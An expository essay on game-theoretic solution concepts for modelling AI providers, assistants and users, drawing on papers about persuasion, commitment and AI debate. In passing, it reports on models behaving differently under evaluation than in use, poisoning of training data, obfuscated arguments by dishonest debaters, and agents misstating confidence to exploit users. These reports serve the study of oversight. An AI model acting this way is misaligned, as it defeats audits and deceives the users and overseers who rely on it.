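# Choosing a solution concept for human-AI interaction: Nash, Stackelberg, persuasion, correlation and bounded rationality

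## What does a solution concept assume about an AI system and its users?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A description of a game lists the players, their options, and how much each values every possible outcome. To predict the outcome, an analyst also needs a solution concept, a rule that picks out which outcomes to expect given what the players know and how they reason. The best known is Nash equilibrium, from around 1950. Others cover cases in which one side moves first, controls what the other side learns, or makes mistakes.

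Researchers who model how people use AI systems have borrowed most of these solution concepts. The choice matters because two concepts applied to the same chatbot and user can lead to different conclusions about whether the user gains anything from the conversation.

In a simple example, an AI adviser helps a user decide whether to buy a product that is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise. Only the adviser can tell which. The user gets +1 for buying a good product, -1 for buying a bad one and 0 for not buying. The adviser gets 1 for any purchase. The adviser and the user are the players, and these numbers are their payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan. The adviser's strategy specifies what to report when the product is good and when it is bad, perhaps with some randomness, and the user's strategy specifies what to do after each report. A belief is the probability a player gives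 to something that player cannot see. A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. A user who thinks the product is good with probability p expects p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1 from buying, so the best response is to buy if p is above one half and not to buy if it is below.

The example adapts one from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants just verdicts, and 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Unlike the shopper, the judge also earns 1 for a correct acquittal. But in each state, the difference in payoff between acting and not acting is the same for both, so they face the same decision.

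### The concepts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Formally, u_i(s_i*, s_-i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_-i*) for every player i and every alternative s_i, where u_i is player i's payoff and s_-i is everyone else's strategies. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which two AI agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, both earn 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10, and the same incentive to undercut exists at every lower quality above 0. The only equilibrium is therefore quality 0, even though neither agent's payoff ever differs by more than 4 from what people wanted.

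In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) found the usual justification for expecting players to reach a Nash equilibrium close to circular, since each player plays their part because they expect the others to play theirs. He argued that Nash equilibrium makes sense if, for some reason, each player already knows the others' strategies. That is a strong assumption to make about someone using a new assistant for the first time.

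A player is committed when something binds them to a strategy before the other side acts, even if they would later do better by breaking it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes the commitment and best responds. The leader picks the strategy x that maximises u_L(x, b(x)), where b(x) is the follower's best response to x, and the follower is usually assumed to break ties in the leader's favour. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a two-by-two example in which the leader gets a payoff of 2 when both sides move at once. The leader gets 3.5 by committing to a fair coin toss between two actions, because this changes the follower's response, even though one of the actions is worse for the leader whatever the follower does.

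Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. It is more a kind of game than a solution concept, and analysts usually solve it with a version of Nash equilibrium: the sender picks the best message after seeing the facts, and the receiver draws the correct inference from the sender's strategy. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. In Bayesian persuasion, the informed sender commits to a rule for releasing information, and the receiver, who knows the rule, updates correctly and acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that correct updating puts only one restriction on the sender. The receiver's beliefs after each possible message, weighted by how often that message arises, must average to the belief held beforehand, which is 0.3 in the adviser example.

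In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player can do better by deviating if the others follow their recommendations. If the mediator recommends action j to player 1 and k to player 2 with probability p(j,k), and u_1 is player 1's payoff, then player 1's obedience constraint is Σ_k p(j,k)[u_1(j,k) - u_1(q,k)] ≥ 0 for every recommended j and every alternative q. Player 2 has a matching constraint. Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers who both swerve get 6 each; if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7; if neither does, both get 0. The mediator picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so the expected payoff is 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A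 driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. Both drivers therefore obey and average 5 each, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium that treats them alike.

All of this assumes that people choose without error, which they do not. Under quantal response, a player picks action a with probability proportional to exp(λu(a)), so better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen. Choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches a best response as the precision λ grows. Garrido-Merchán calculates that when two actions differ by 0.8 in payoff, a player chooses the better one 69 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 98 per cent at λ = 5. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this noisy way while taking the other players' noise into account.

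Level-k models instead limit how many steps of strategic reasoning a player takes. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Suppose each player in a contest picks a number between 0 and 100, aiming for two thirds of the average pick. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level-1 players pick 33 and level-2 players pick 22. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

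Learners need not reason about the other side. In the long run, a no-regret learner does at least about as well on average as the best single fixed action would have done in hindsight. Formally, the largest value, over fixed actions a, of (1/T) Σ_t [u(a, y_t) - u(x_t, y_t)] shrinks towards zero or below, where x_t is the learner's action in round t and y_t the other side's. A no-swap-regret learner would also not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. For example, if both players in rock-paper-scissors make the same throw every round, using each throw a third of the time, they always tie, and neither could have done better by sticking to a single throw. But a player who had replaced every Rock with Paper would have won a third of the rounds and tied the rest.

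### Who the AI player is

To speak of "the AI adviser" as a player hides a decision about who or what receives the payoff of 1.

The adviser may be the provider, the company that trains and deploys the system. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) takes this view. Each provider in its model has its own payoffs and commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how the system continues any exchange. The paper compares this to deploying a language model with fixed weights. Its example is a set of medical models backed by drug companies, each of which favours good treatment but also its backer's drugs. On this reading, the adviser's payoff is a sales commission, and its strategy is the choice of which model to deploy.

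The player may instead be the trained policy, the function from inputs to outputs that training produces. Garrido-Merchán treats training from human feedback as a game in which the designer leads by committing to a reward model, and the optimisation process follows by finding the policy that scores best on it. Once training has stopped, though, the policy looks more like a strategy than a player. A payoff of 1 per purchase then means only that training rewarded purchases, and the policy may not best respond to a kind of user absent from the training data.

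The player may instead be an agent with goals of its own, perhaps goals that nobody intended. Collina and colleagues also allow for this reading, in which misalignment comes from the difficulty of training rather than from a business plan. Frozen weights commit such an agent to less than they seem to. They may fix a disposition to look at each case and then send whatever message best serves its goals, and a sender with that disposition behaves exactly like one that never committed. Conitzer and Oesterheld run into a related difficulty when two people submit computer programs to play on their behalf. Ordinary Nash analysis works if the people are the players, but it doesn't settle how a program that reasons for itself should reason.

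The identity of the player determines whose gain the analyst counts, and largely determines whether commitment is a fair assumption.

### Where the concepts part company

Most of the differences come down to five questions about the deployment.

Solution concepts differ in how firmly they assume the AI side is bound by what it announces. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) treats this as a matter of degree. The sender announces a reporting rule, then learns the facts and may secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise. The model is cheap talk when ρ = 0 and the sender can misreport freely, and Bayesian persuasion when ρ = 1.

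A solution concept also makes an assumption about whether the user can check the AI's claims. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, a sender of checkable information can withhold it but cannot lie. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a verifiable message more generally, as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. For example, a seller could say "the battery lasts at least eight hours" about a battery that lasts twenty hours, but not about one that lasts six. In the model of Fréchette and colleagues, stronger commitment makes communication more informative when nobody can check the claims and less informative when somebody can, so binding the AI side does not always leave the user better informed. Checking can also replace binding. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) recounts that a sender can reach the full persuasion payoff without promising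 to disclose if the choice of test is public and its results are verifiable.

Solution concepts differ in whether they assume the user can see what the AI side has committed to. In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the reporting rule beforehand. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that in cheap talk the rule appears only in the equilibrium analysis. A secret commitment does not make the AI side a leader, because the follower cannot respond to a commitment it cannot see.

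The choice of solution concept depends partly on whether several users receive linked signals. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, place persuasion and correlated equilibrium in a single family. Bayesian persuasion has one receiver and a better-informed designer, while the classic correlated equilibrium has many players and a mediator who knows no more than they do. An assistant may both know more than its users and advise many of them at once, and Bergemann and Morris call that case Bayes correlated equilibrium.

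The remaining question is how well the user reasons. The table shows the standard form of each concept, but analysts also mix them. For example, *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) combines linked recommendations with noisy choice.

| Concept | Is the AI side bound? | Does the user see the rule? | Can the AI side misstate facts? | Linked signals? | How the user reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
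| Nash equilibrium with cheap talk | No | No, but infers it correctly | Yes | No | Best response, correct beliefs |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Depends on the game | No | Best response to what he or she observes |
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes | Yes | Only as the announced rule allows | No | Correct updating, then best response |
| Correlated equilibrium | Yes, to the joint pattern | Knows the pattern, sees only his or her own part | Not at issue | Yes | Best response to each recommendation |
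| Quantal response | Either | Either | Either | Usually no | Noisy, with precision λ |
| Level-k | Either | Works from a guess about the other side | Either | No | k steps deep |
| No-regret learning | Either | Not needed | Either | Not needed | Adjusts to past payoffs |

### Manipulation, deference and exploitation

Manipulation here means steering a user's beliefs or choices toward the AI side's goal by selecting, distorting or timing information. A model contains manipulation if the AI's rule for sending messages differs from the rule that would serve the user best, and this difference changes what the user believes or does in a way that raises the AI side's expected payoff. This test does not refer to intentions. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly defines deception by the effect of signals on a receiver's beliefs and actions, but requires the beliefs to be false.

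Other definitions are narrower. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves "manipulation" for influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reserves it for covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, and she reasons perfectly, but she can still be steered. Neither narrow definition counts this as manipulation. An analyst who combined either one with Bayesian persuasion would find no manipulation in any deployment, which is a reason to prefer the broad definition when comparing solution concepts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sorts definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A game model can represent incentives as payoffs, covertness as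 whether the user sees the rule, and harm as the user's losses. It can represent intent only if the AI player is an agent with goals.

Deference means following an AI system's recommendation in place of one's own judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures it as the probability that a person's final choice matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from what the person would have chosen alone. In the adviser example, a user left alone never buys, so deference is the probability of buying after being advised to buy. Frequent deference is not by itself a sign of foolishness, since Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that anything a committed sender can achieve, it can achieve with recommendations that a rational receiver always follows. The 2024 paper therefore also compares people with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's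 advice equally often, but in the cases where accepting it helps most. This comparison distinguishes relying on the system too much from relying on it in the wrong cases.

Exploitation is the AI side's gain, at the user's expense, from a predictable weakness in how the user responds or learns. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies users who delegate tasks to an agent that may misstate its confidence, offers a way to separate exploitation from other losses. The user's payoff with an honest agent, minus a naive user's payoff with a strategic one, splits into two parts. The first is the loss from information that the agent's strategy destroyed, which even the most sophisticated user suffers. The second is exploitation, which a user with correct beliefs would recover by best responding to the agent's strategy. Nash equilibrium, Stackelberg equilibrium and Bayesian persuasion all assume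 that the user best responds with correct beliefs, so exploitation in this sense is zero in all three and can arise only in models where the user reasons or learns imperfectly.

### Two benchmarks for harm

Harm to a user can usefully be measured against the user's payoff with no AI and the payoff with a perfectly aligned AI. Collina and colleagues define a perfectly aligned provider as one that chooses its conversation rule to maximise the user's payoff, given that the user best responds to it. A user can get less than this and still benefit from the system, as long as the payoff stays above what they would get with no AI. *The Confidence Game* combines both comparisons by expressing losses as a percentage of what an honest agent would add, so a loss above 100 per cent leaves the user worse off than with no agent. When every agent was strategic, the naive user's loss was 562 per cent with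 no able agents and 36 per cent when all the agents were able.

The aligned-AI benchmark can fall below the no-AI benchmark when a third party anticipates what the AI will do. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender whose AI always reveals useful facts because, once it has seen them, revealing them always helps. An attacker who anticipates this changes plan, leaving the defender worse off than with no AI. Letting the AI commit beforehand to an uninformative policy restores the no-AI outcome. The aligned benchmark should therefore be an aligned AI that can commit, as in the definition by Collina and colleagues, because such an AI can always choose to reveal nothing.

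The adviser example has no third party, and its two benchmarks are no advice and aligned advice. Without advice, the user's belief stays at 0.3 and the expected payoff from buying is 2 × 0.3 - 1 = -0.4, so the user doesn't buy and both sides get 0. An aligned adviser reports the quality truthfully, the user buys only the good products, and each side gets 0.3. If the adviser's payoff rises above 0.3, the user must be buying some bad products, each of which lowers the user's payoff by 1.

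## Is a deployed AI system a committed leader?

When we call an AI provider a Stackelberg leader, we assume that it is committed to a strategy and that users can see the commitment. A simple game shows how much this assumption matters. The provider builds an assistant that gives either quick or careful answers, and the user either checks the answers or relies on them. The table gives the provider's payoff, then the user's.

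| | User checks | User relies |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Careful answers | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Giving quick answers raises the provider's payoff by 1 whatever the user does, and the user's reliance raises it by 2. The user wants to check quick answers and rely on careful ones. If both sides choose at the same time, the provider gives quick answers and the user, expecting this, checks them. The provider gets 2 and the user gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

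Now suppose the provider commits to a strategy and the user observes it before choosing. If the provider commits to careful answers, the user relies on them, and the provider gets 3 and the user 1. The provider can do better by making each answer careful with probability one half. The user then gets 0.5 on average from either checking or relying, and if the user relies when indifferent, the provider gets 3.5, the average of 4 and 3. This assumption about the tie matters little, because at 51 per cent careful the user strictly prefers to rely and the provider still gets 3.49.

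The user ends up with half the Nash payoff, despite knowing the odds and responding to them correctly. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at once, but the follower has no such guarantee. In this game, 3.5 is also the most the provider can get against a user who best responds, though it may get more against a user who learns by trial and error.

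In other games, commitment helps both sides. Suppose careful answers benefit even a user who checks them, so that the user's payoffs in the bottom row rise from 0 and 1 to 2 and 4. The Nash outcome still gives the provider 2 and the user 1. Committing to careful answers gives them 3 and 4, and the provider's favourite commitment, one careful answer in three, gives them 3⅔ and 1⅓. The provider still reduces care until the user is indifferent between checking and relying, but the user gains because careful answers are now valuable even to a user who checks. In the original game, more care made checking less worthwhile.

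In a mixed commitment, the provider must commit to the probabilities themselves. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, distinguish this from choosing at random which fixed behaviour to commit to. If the provider tossed a coin to choose between a quick and a careful assistant and showed the user the result, the user would check the quick one and rely on the careful one, and the provider would average 2.5. The provider gets 3.5 only when the user knows how often answers are careful but cannot tell whether a particular answer is. This fits a language model whose reliability people know on average but not case by case.

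### What binds a provider

One reason to treat deployment as commitment is that a provider settles a model's weights before release. These are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The same weights can serve millions of people, and changing them takes time and money. Users adapt to the finished product. Providers also publish rules of behaviour that outsiders can hold them to, such as the Constitution and the Model Spec, which *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites as standards for models.

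But an assistant's behaviour can change even if each model's weights are fixed. The provider, or a business that builds on its model, can place hidden instructions ahead of the conversation. Memory and personalisation make the same model behave differently for different people. A provider can also replace the model behind a product's name without telling anyone.

How firmly a provider is bound depends on the cost of changing course. *A Continuum of Commitment* (Weber, 2014) models a game in which a player announces an action, the other side responds, and the first player can then change the action at a cost. In the quick-or-careful game, a provider that has promised careful answers gains 1 by switching to quick ones once the user relies on the promise, so the promise is credible only if the switching cost is above 1. A provider that has promised the even mix gains only 0.5 by switching, so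 a cost above 0.5 is enough. A switching cost between 0.5 and 1 therefore makes the even mix credible but not careful answers, which are better for the user. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest way to switch, so the expense of retraining does not bind a provider that can get the same effect by adding one line of hidden instructions.

Published rules raise a different difficulty because most of them narrow behaviour without fixing it. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier) studies a leader who can commit only to a set of actions and later picks one from it. If the available sets divide a line of possible actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between what she would get with no commitment and with full commitment. With other kinds of sets, she may do worse than with no commitment. In the quick-or-careful game, a rule promising care in at least half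 of all answers would earn the provider the full 3.5. Everyone would expect the provider to take only the minimum care, which is just enough to keep users relying on the system, so users should expect no more than the minimum such a rule promises.

Users' beliefs about the commitment also matter, because they can be wrong. Suppose the provider has committed to careful answers but users cannot tell. They expect quick answers and check them, so the provider gets 1 and the user gets 0, which is worse for both than the Nash outcome. If users instead believe in a commitment that does not exist, they rely on quick answers, and the provider gets 4 while the user gets 0. A user with correct beliefs would have checked and got 1, so this loss is exploitation. An honest provider therefore has good reason to make its commitment visible, and a dishonest one has good reason to fake one.

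A provider can benefit from committing to a policy even if only some users can see it. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the leader commits without knowing whether the follower will observe the commitment. We can apply it to the quick-or-careful game by assuming that a share s of users can see the provider's policy. Moving from all quick answers to the even mix lowers the provider's payoff by 0.5 for each user who cannot see the change and raises it by 1.5 for each user who can, because those who see it switch from checking to relying. The provider therefore gains overall if 1.5s > 0.5(1 - s), that is, if more than a quarter of users can see the policy. Users who cannot see it then also get careful answers half the time.

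This spillover requires the provider to treat everyone alike. Personalisation undermines it, because a provider that recognises its inspectors can be careful only with them. The model itself can also undermine it. Kim and colleagues list among current risks that models behave differently under evaluation than in ordinary use. If a model does so, even an accurate audit reveals only its policy for audits.

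### Commitments that users see imperfectly

Most users have some evidence about an assistant, such as their own experience, other people's complaints and published test scores. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that the slightest noise in observation removes the first mover's advantage. Researchers have disputed since then whether imperfect evidence is enough to preserve commitment.

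The quick-or-careful game illustrates his argument. Suppose the provider is certain to choose careful answers, and the user gets a signal that matches the provider's choice 99 per cent of the time. A user who knows this and sees the signal for "quick" must conclude that the signal is wrong, and so relies on the answer anyway. But if the user relies on the answer whatever the signal, the provider does better with quick answers, so it cannot be an equilibrium for the provider to choose careful answers with certainty. In the only equilibrium where nobody randomises, the provider gives quick answers and the user always checks, just as if there were no signal. For people who cannot inspect a model, this means that if they are already certain the provider is careful, they will dismiss every bad answer as a fluke, and the evidence will give the provider no reason to be careful.

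Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If mixed strategies are allowed and noise is small, the game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In this equilibrium, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the provider is careful with probability 1 - ε. The user always relies after a "careful" signal and relies with probability (1 - 4ε)/(2 - 4ε) after a "quick" signal. At 1 per cent noise, the provider is careful 99 per cent of the time, the user relies after 49 per cent of "quick" signals, and the payoffs are 2.99 and 0.99. At 10 per cent noise, the payoffs are about 2.88 and 0.90.

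Here the provider's occasional quick answers keep the signal informative, and the user's occasional checks keep the provider careful. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes the equilibria of Bagwell's example, which has the same best responses as the game above, and finds that the high-commitment equilibrium survives as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the provider is hardly ever careful. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome, but a user can't be sure that a given market has settled there.

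A similar but weaker result holds with more leaders and followers. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, except for special payoffs, when observation is slightly noisy the game still has an outcome close to at least one of those possible under perfect observation. The result does not guarantee that this is the outcome the leaders prefer.

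Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute on students in Berlin, using a game with the same best responses and leader payoffs 1.6 times those in the table. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip from an urn, which determined whether the signal written on the outside was right. Forty students played with perfect observation, forty with 1 per cent noise and forty with 10 per cent. Each student played five rounds, with a new partner each round.

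Bagwell's prediction was reasonably accurate at first under 10 per cent noise, when only 7 of the 20 leaders chose the commitment action. By the fifth round 14 did, as did 19 of 20 under 1 per cent noise. In a further ten-round session with 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 3 of 11 leaders in the first round to 9 in each of the last three. Followers mostly believed the signal. Across the noisy games, only 16 of the 212 who saw the commitment signal gave the response that Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. Leaders learned that followers trusted the signal and took advantage of that trust. The leaders' choices also fit van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, but followers saw the other signal too rarely for a strong test of whether their responses fit it too.

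The experiment suggests that a provider can lead even when users have only a rough view of its policy, but two features of the design limit its relevance to AI products. First, the signals were wrong only by chance, at known odds, whereas a provider often writes the description of its own system. Second, followers opened the envelope after each round, so a leader could not hide a deception. Someone who takes an assistant's advice about a pension may never find out whether it misled them. Because people readily treat a signal as the fact it stands for, a false commitment can influence them as much as a real one.

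Observation can also be accurate but time-consuming, as when a user has to spend an afternoon reading technical documentation. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies two rivals who exert effort to win a prize, such as a favourable law. The second can pay to see how much effort the first has made. In equilibrium, the second can already work out the first's choice, so has no reason to pay. But if the second never looks, the first cannot influence the second by making more or less effort. Any cost of looking, however small, therefore leads to the same outcome as simultaneous play. The first rival cannot regain this influence by randomising, because they always have a single best level of effort and will choose it.

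The result changes if the second rival can pay to see how well the first has performed. Performance depends partly on luck, so the second can learn from seeing it even when the first's effort is perfectly predictable. Commitment then keeps its full value as long as the cost of looking is low enough. There is a loose analogy with AI. A user who thinks they know how much a company invests in accuracy has no reason to read its account of that investment, but may well look up this month's error rate. A company that expects users to do so has a reason to keep the rate low.

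In a game with a few fixed actions, mixed strategies preserve the value of commitment when observation is costly, much as they do when it is noisy. Morgan and Várdy recount this result from earlier work by Várdy. Suppose that in the quick-or-careful game the user must pay a cost c, below one half, to find out which kind of answer the assistant gives. In one equilibrium, the provider is careful with probability 1 - c, and the user looks half the time and otherwise relies on the answer without looking. The provider's payoff is then 3 and the user's is 1 - c. In the equilibrium without randomising, the user never looks, and the payoffs are 2 and 1.

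Imperfect reasoning can also restore the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the negative result to several standard models of competition between firms, but finds that commitment regains its value under quantal response, because a leader who sometimes errs is worth observing. Morgan and Várdy also cite work by Maggi in which the leader's private information can have the same effect. That may be the closest case to an AI product, since users rarely know what a provider is aiming for and so cannot work out its policy by reasoning alone. Bagwell's result is best read as a warning about models in which users know the provider's motives perfectly but observe its behaviour imperfectly.

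### When the choice matters less

In some games the leader doesn't need to know whether the follower is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues looked for such games among security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over a set of targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. Police have used security games to schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, and the US air marshals have used them to assign officers to flights. Protecting a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the two sides may value targets differently.

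They proved that every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of the group. The defender's Nash strategies are those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. A committed defender who left that payoff higher than necessary could gain by rearranging the guards to protect the most tempting targets a little better while keeping them the most tempting. The best commitment must therefore minimize that payoff too. It also doesn't matter which Nash equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because any defender strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another.

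If the defender cannot cover just part of a group, the equivalence can fail badly. In one of their examples, a single guard covers either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4. If site 1 is attacked, the defender gets 10 with the guard there and 9 without. If site 2 is attacked, the defender gets -2 with the guard there and -3 without. The attacker has no interest in sites 3 and 4. When the attacker can see the plan, the defender guards the first pair only half the time, which makes site 1 as attractive to the attacker as site 2, and gets 9.5. When the attacker cannot see the plan, the defender gains nothing by guarding sites 3 and 4, so the guard stays with the first pair, the attacker prefers site 2, and the defender gets -2. Air marshals face this kind of restriction because they must fly complete tours.

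The equivalence also fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once. A visible guard can deter an attack on a sensitive target even if the guard would do little to stop it, whereas an invisible guard deters nobody and is better placed elsewhere. In an example with three targets and two simultaneous attacks, the defender's payoff is -5 under commitment and -12.5 in the Nash equilibrium. To see how common such failures are, Korzhyk and colleagues tested many settings, generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94 per cent of games, even when guards had to cover whole groups of targets. Failures were much more frequent with two or three attacks.

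Kim and colleagues propose security games for overseeing AI. In one example, an auditor commits to a random plan for rechecking training data, and an attacker decides which data to corrupt. Kim and colleagues accept that attackers will not see the whole plan, but defend the Stackelberg assumption as the cautious one. They report that some successful attacks have used about 250 poisoned documents, and others have corrupted 1 to 5 per cent of the human preference data used to tune a model. If each item of data is a target, the equivalence theorem gives them little support, because these attacks strike many targets at once, and Stackelberg and Nash strategies can then differ.

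Their caution nonetheless looks sensible in the example with three targets. If the defender plans for an attacker who is watching, but the attacker isn't watching and plays the Nash equilibrium, the defender gets -12.83 instead of -12.5, a loss of 0.33. With the opposite mistake, the defender loses 7.5, getting -12.5 when a visible plan would have brought -5. One example doesn't establish a general rule, but an auditor can run the same comparison with their own estimates.

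### Who adapts to whom

The overseer leads in those security games, while the provider leads in the quick-or-careful game. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study a decision-maker who deploys a predictive model and people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result from it. They argue that neither side is inherently the leader or the follower, and that the order of play depends on how often each side updates.

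If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers study it and write emails that get through, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's success depends on how many emails get past the filter after it has reacted. A sensible spammer anticipates that reaction, so the spammers now lead. Ride-sharing drivers have deliberately led a pricing algorithm in the same way. Zrnic and colleagues describe drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen.

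Their theorems show that if the decision-maker updates much more slowly than the people it judges, and those people are no-regret learners, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads. If it updates much faster, play approaches the equilibrium in which the people lead. The faster side has time to reach its best response before the slower side moves again, and the slower side learns to choose with that response in mind. The proofs need further conditions, including limits on how abruptly losses can change. Garrido-Merchán makes the related point that, in training, treating the other side as a fixed environment is correct only if that side is frozen rather than still learning.

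A system that retrains quickly on user behaviour therefore gives up its position as leader. This hurts the provider in the quick-or-careful game. A system that keeps choosing the best response to users' current behaviour will always give quick answers, because these give the provider a higher payoff whether users check or rely. Users who expect this will check, and the payoffs return to 2 and 1. The user does better than under the even mix but no better than under a commitment to careful answers. In the version where care benefits users who check, both sides are worse off.

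Both sides can also do better when the model follows. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a model uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted score. Suppose B is 2 and the true effect of the features has size 1. If the model leads, people shift by the full 2, gain 0.4 in predicted score and add 0.4 to the model's loss. If people lead, they shift by only 1, gain 0.5 and add 0.25 to the loss. They shift less because they know that a model retrained on heavily manipulated features would give those features less weight. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. In simulations with a classifier instead of the regression, both sides again did at least as well when people led.

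The model treats the population as a single player, but one user among millions barely affects an assistant's next round of training. That user has no reason to anticipate the training and responds to the assistant as it is. To lead, users need to coordinate, as the drivers did. Memory and personalisation can let a single user lead, because they make the system adapt to one person. Someone who complains whenever an assistant disagrees with them may be leading without knowing it. Laboratory experiments with fast- and slow-adapting machines provide evidence on how readily people take that role.

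The layers of a single product can change at different rates, with weights changing every few months, hidden instructions within a day, and memory with every conversation. The provider may lead in the slow layers and follow in the fast ones. An analyst who calls the whole product a committed leader has to say which layer produces the behaviour in question and how fast users adapt to it.

### Fixing the order of play on purpose

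Designers of oversight schemes can choose the order of play, and in at least one scheme the guarantee depends on that order. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to judge, narrowing the dispute until a person can settle what is left. The method is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims too hard for anyone to check. For example, the debater asserts that a very large number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be beyond any computer, so the opponent can't point to the false claim.

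In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) change the opponent's task. A prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains at Bob's expense if she is right and loses if she is wrong, and human judgement settles the matter in the last round. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it either, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the subclaims, and she will have no reliable way to correct him.

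Alice has to lead and Bob has to follow. An honest Alice can safely go first because, under the conditions below, her strategy wins against any Bob, however powerful. Bob needs to produce probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, without using vastly more computing power than she does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. They prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading, she answers correctly with probability above 1 - 5ε, where ε is a small allowance for error.

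In a finite zero-sum game, the order of play normally doesn't matter if both sides can randomise freely. In prover-estimator debate, each side chooses a single program, and Bob's is built from Alice's, so we can't rely on this result to swap their roles.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim herself, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. Stability is measured by a parameter ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. For example, if the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If no stable argument exists, the scheme rejects correct answers along with incorrect ones, which is safe but unhelpful. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth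 of the argument. When ρ is 4 and d is 5, this reward is 1/4,096. Training would then have to come within ε/4,096 of equilibrium for the guarantee to apply. The size of Bob's program also grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), which is 4,096 in this example.

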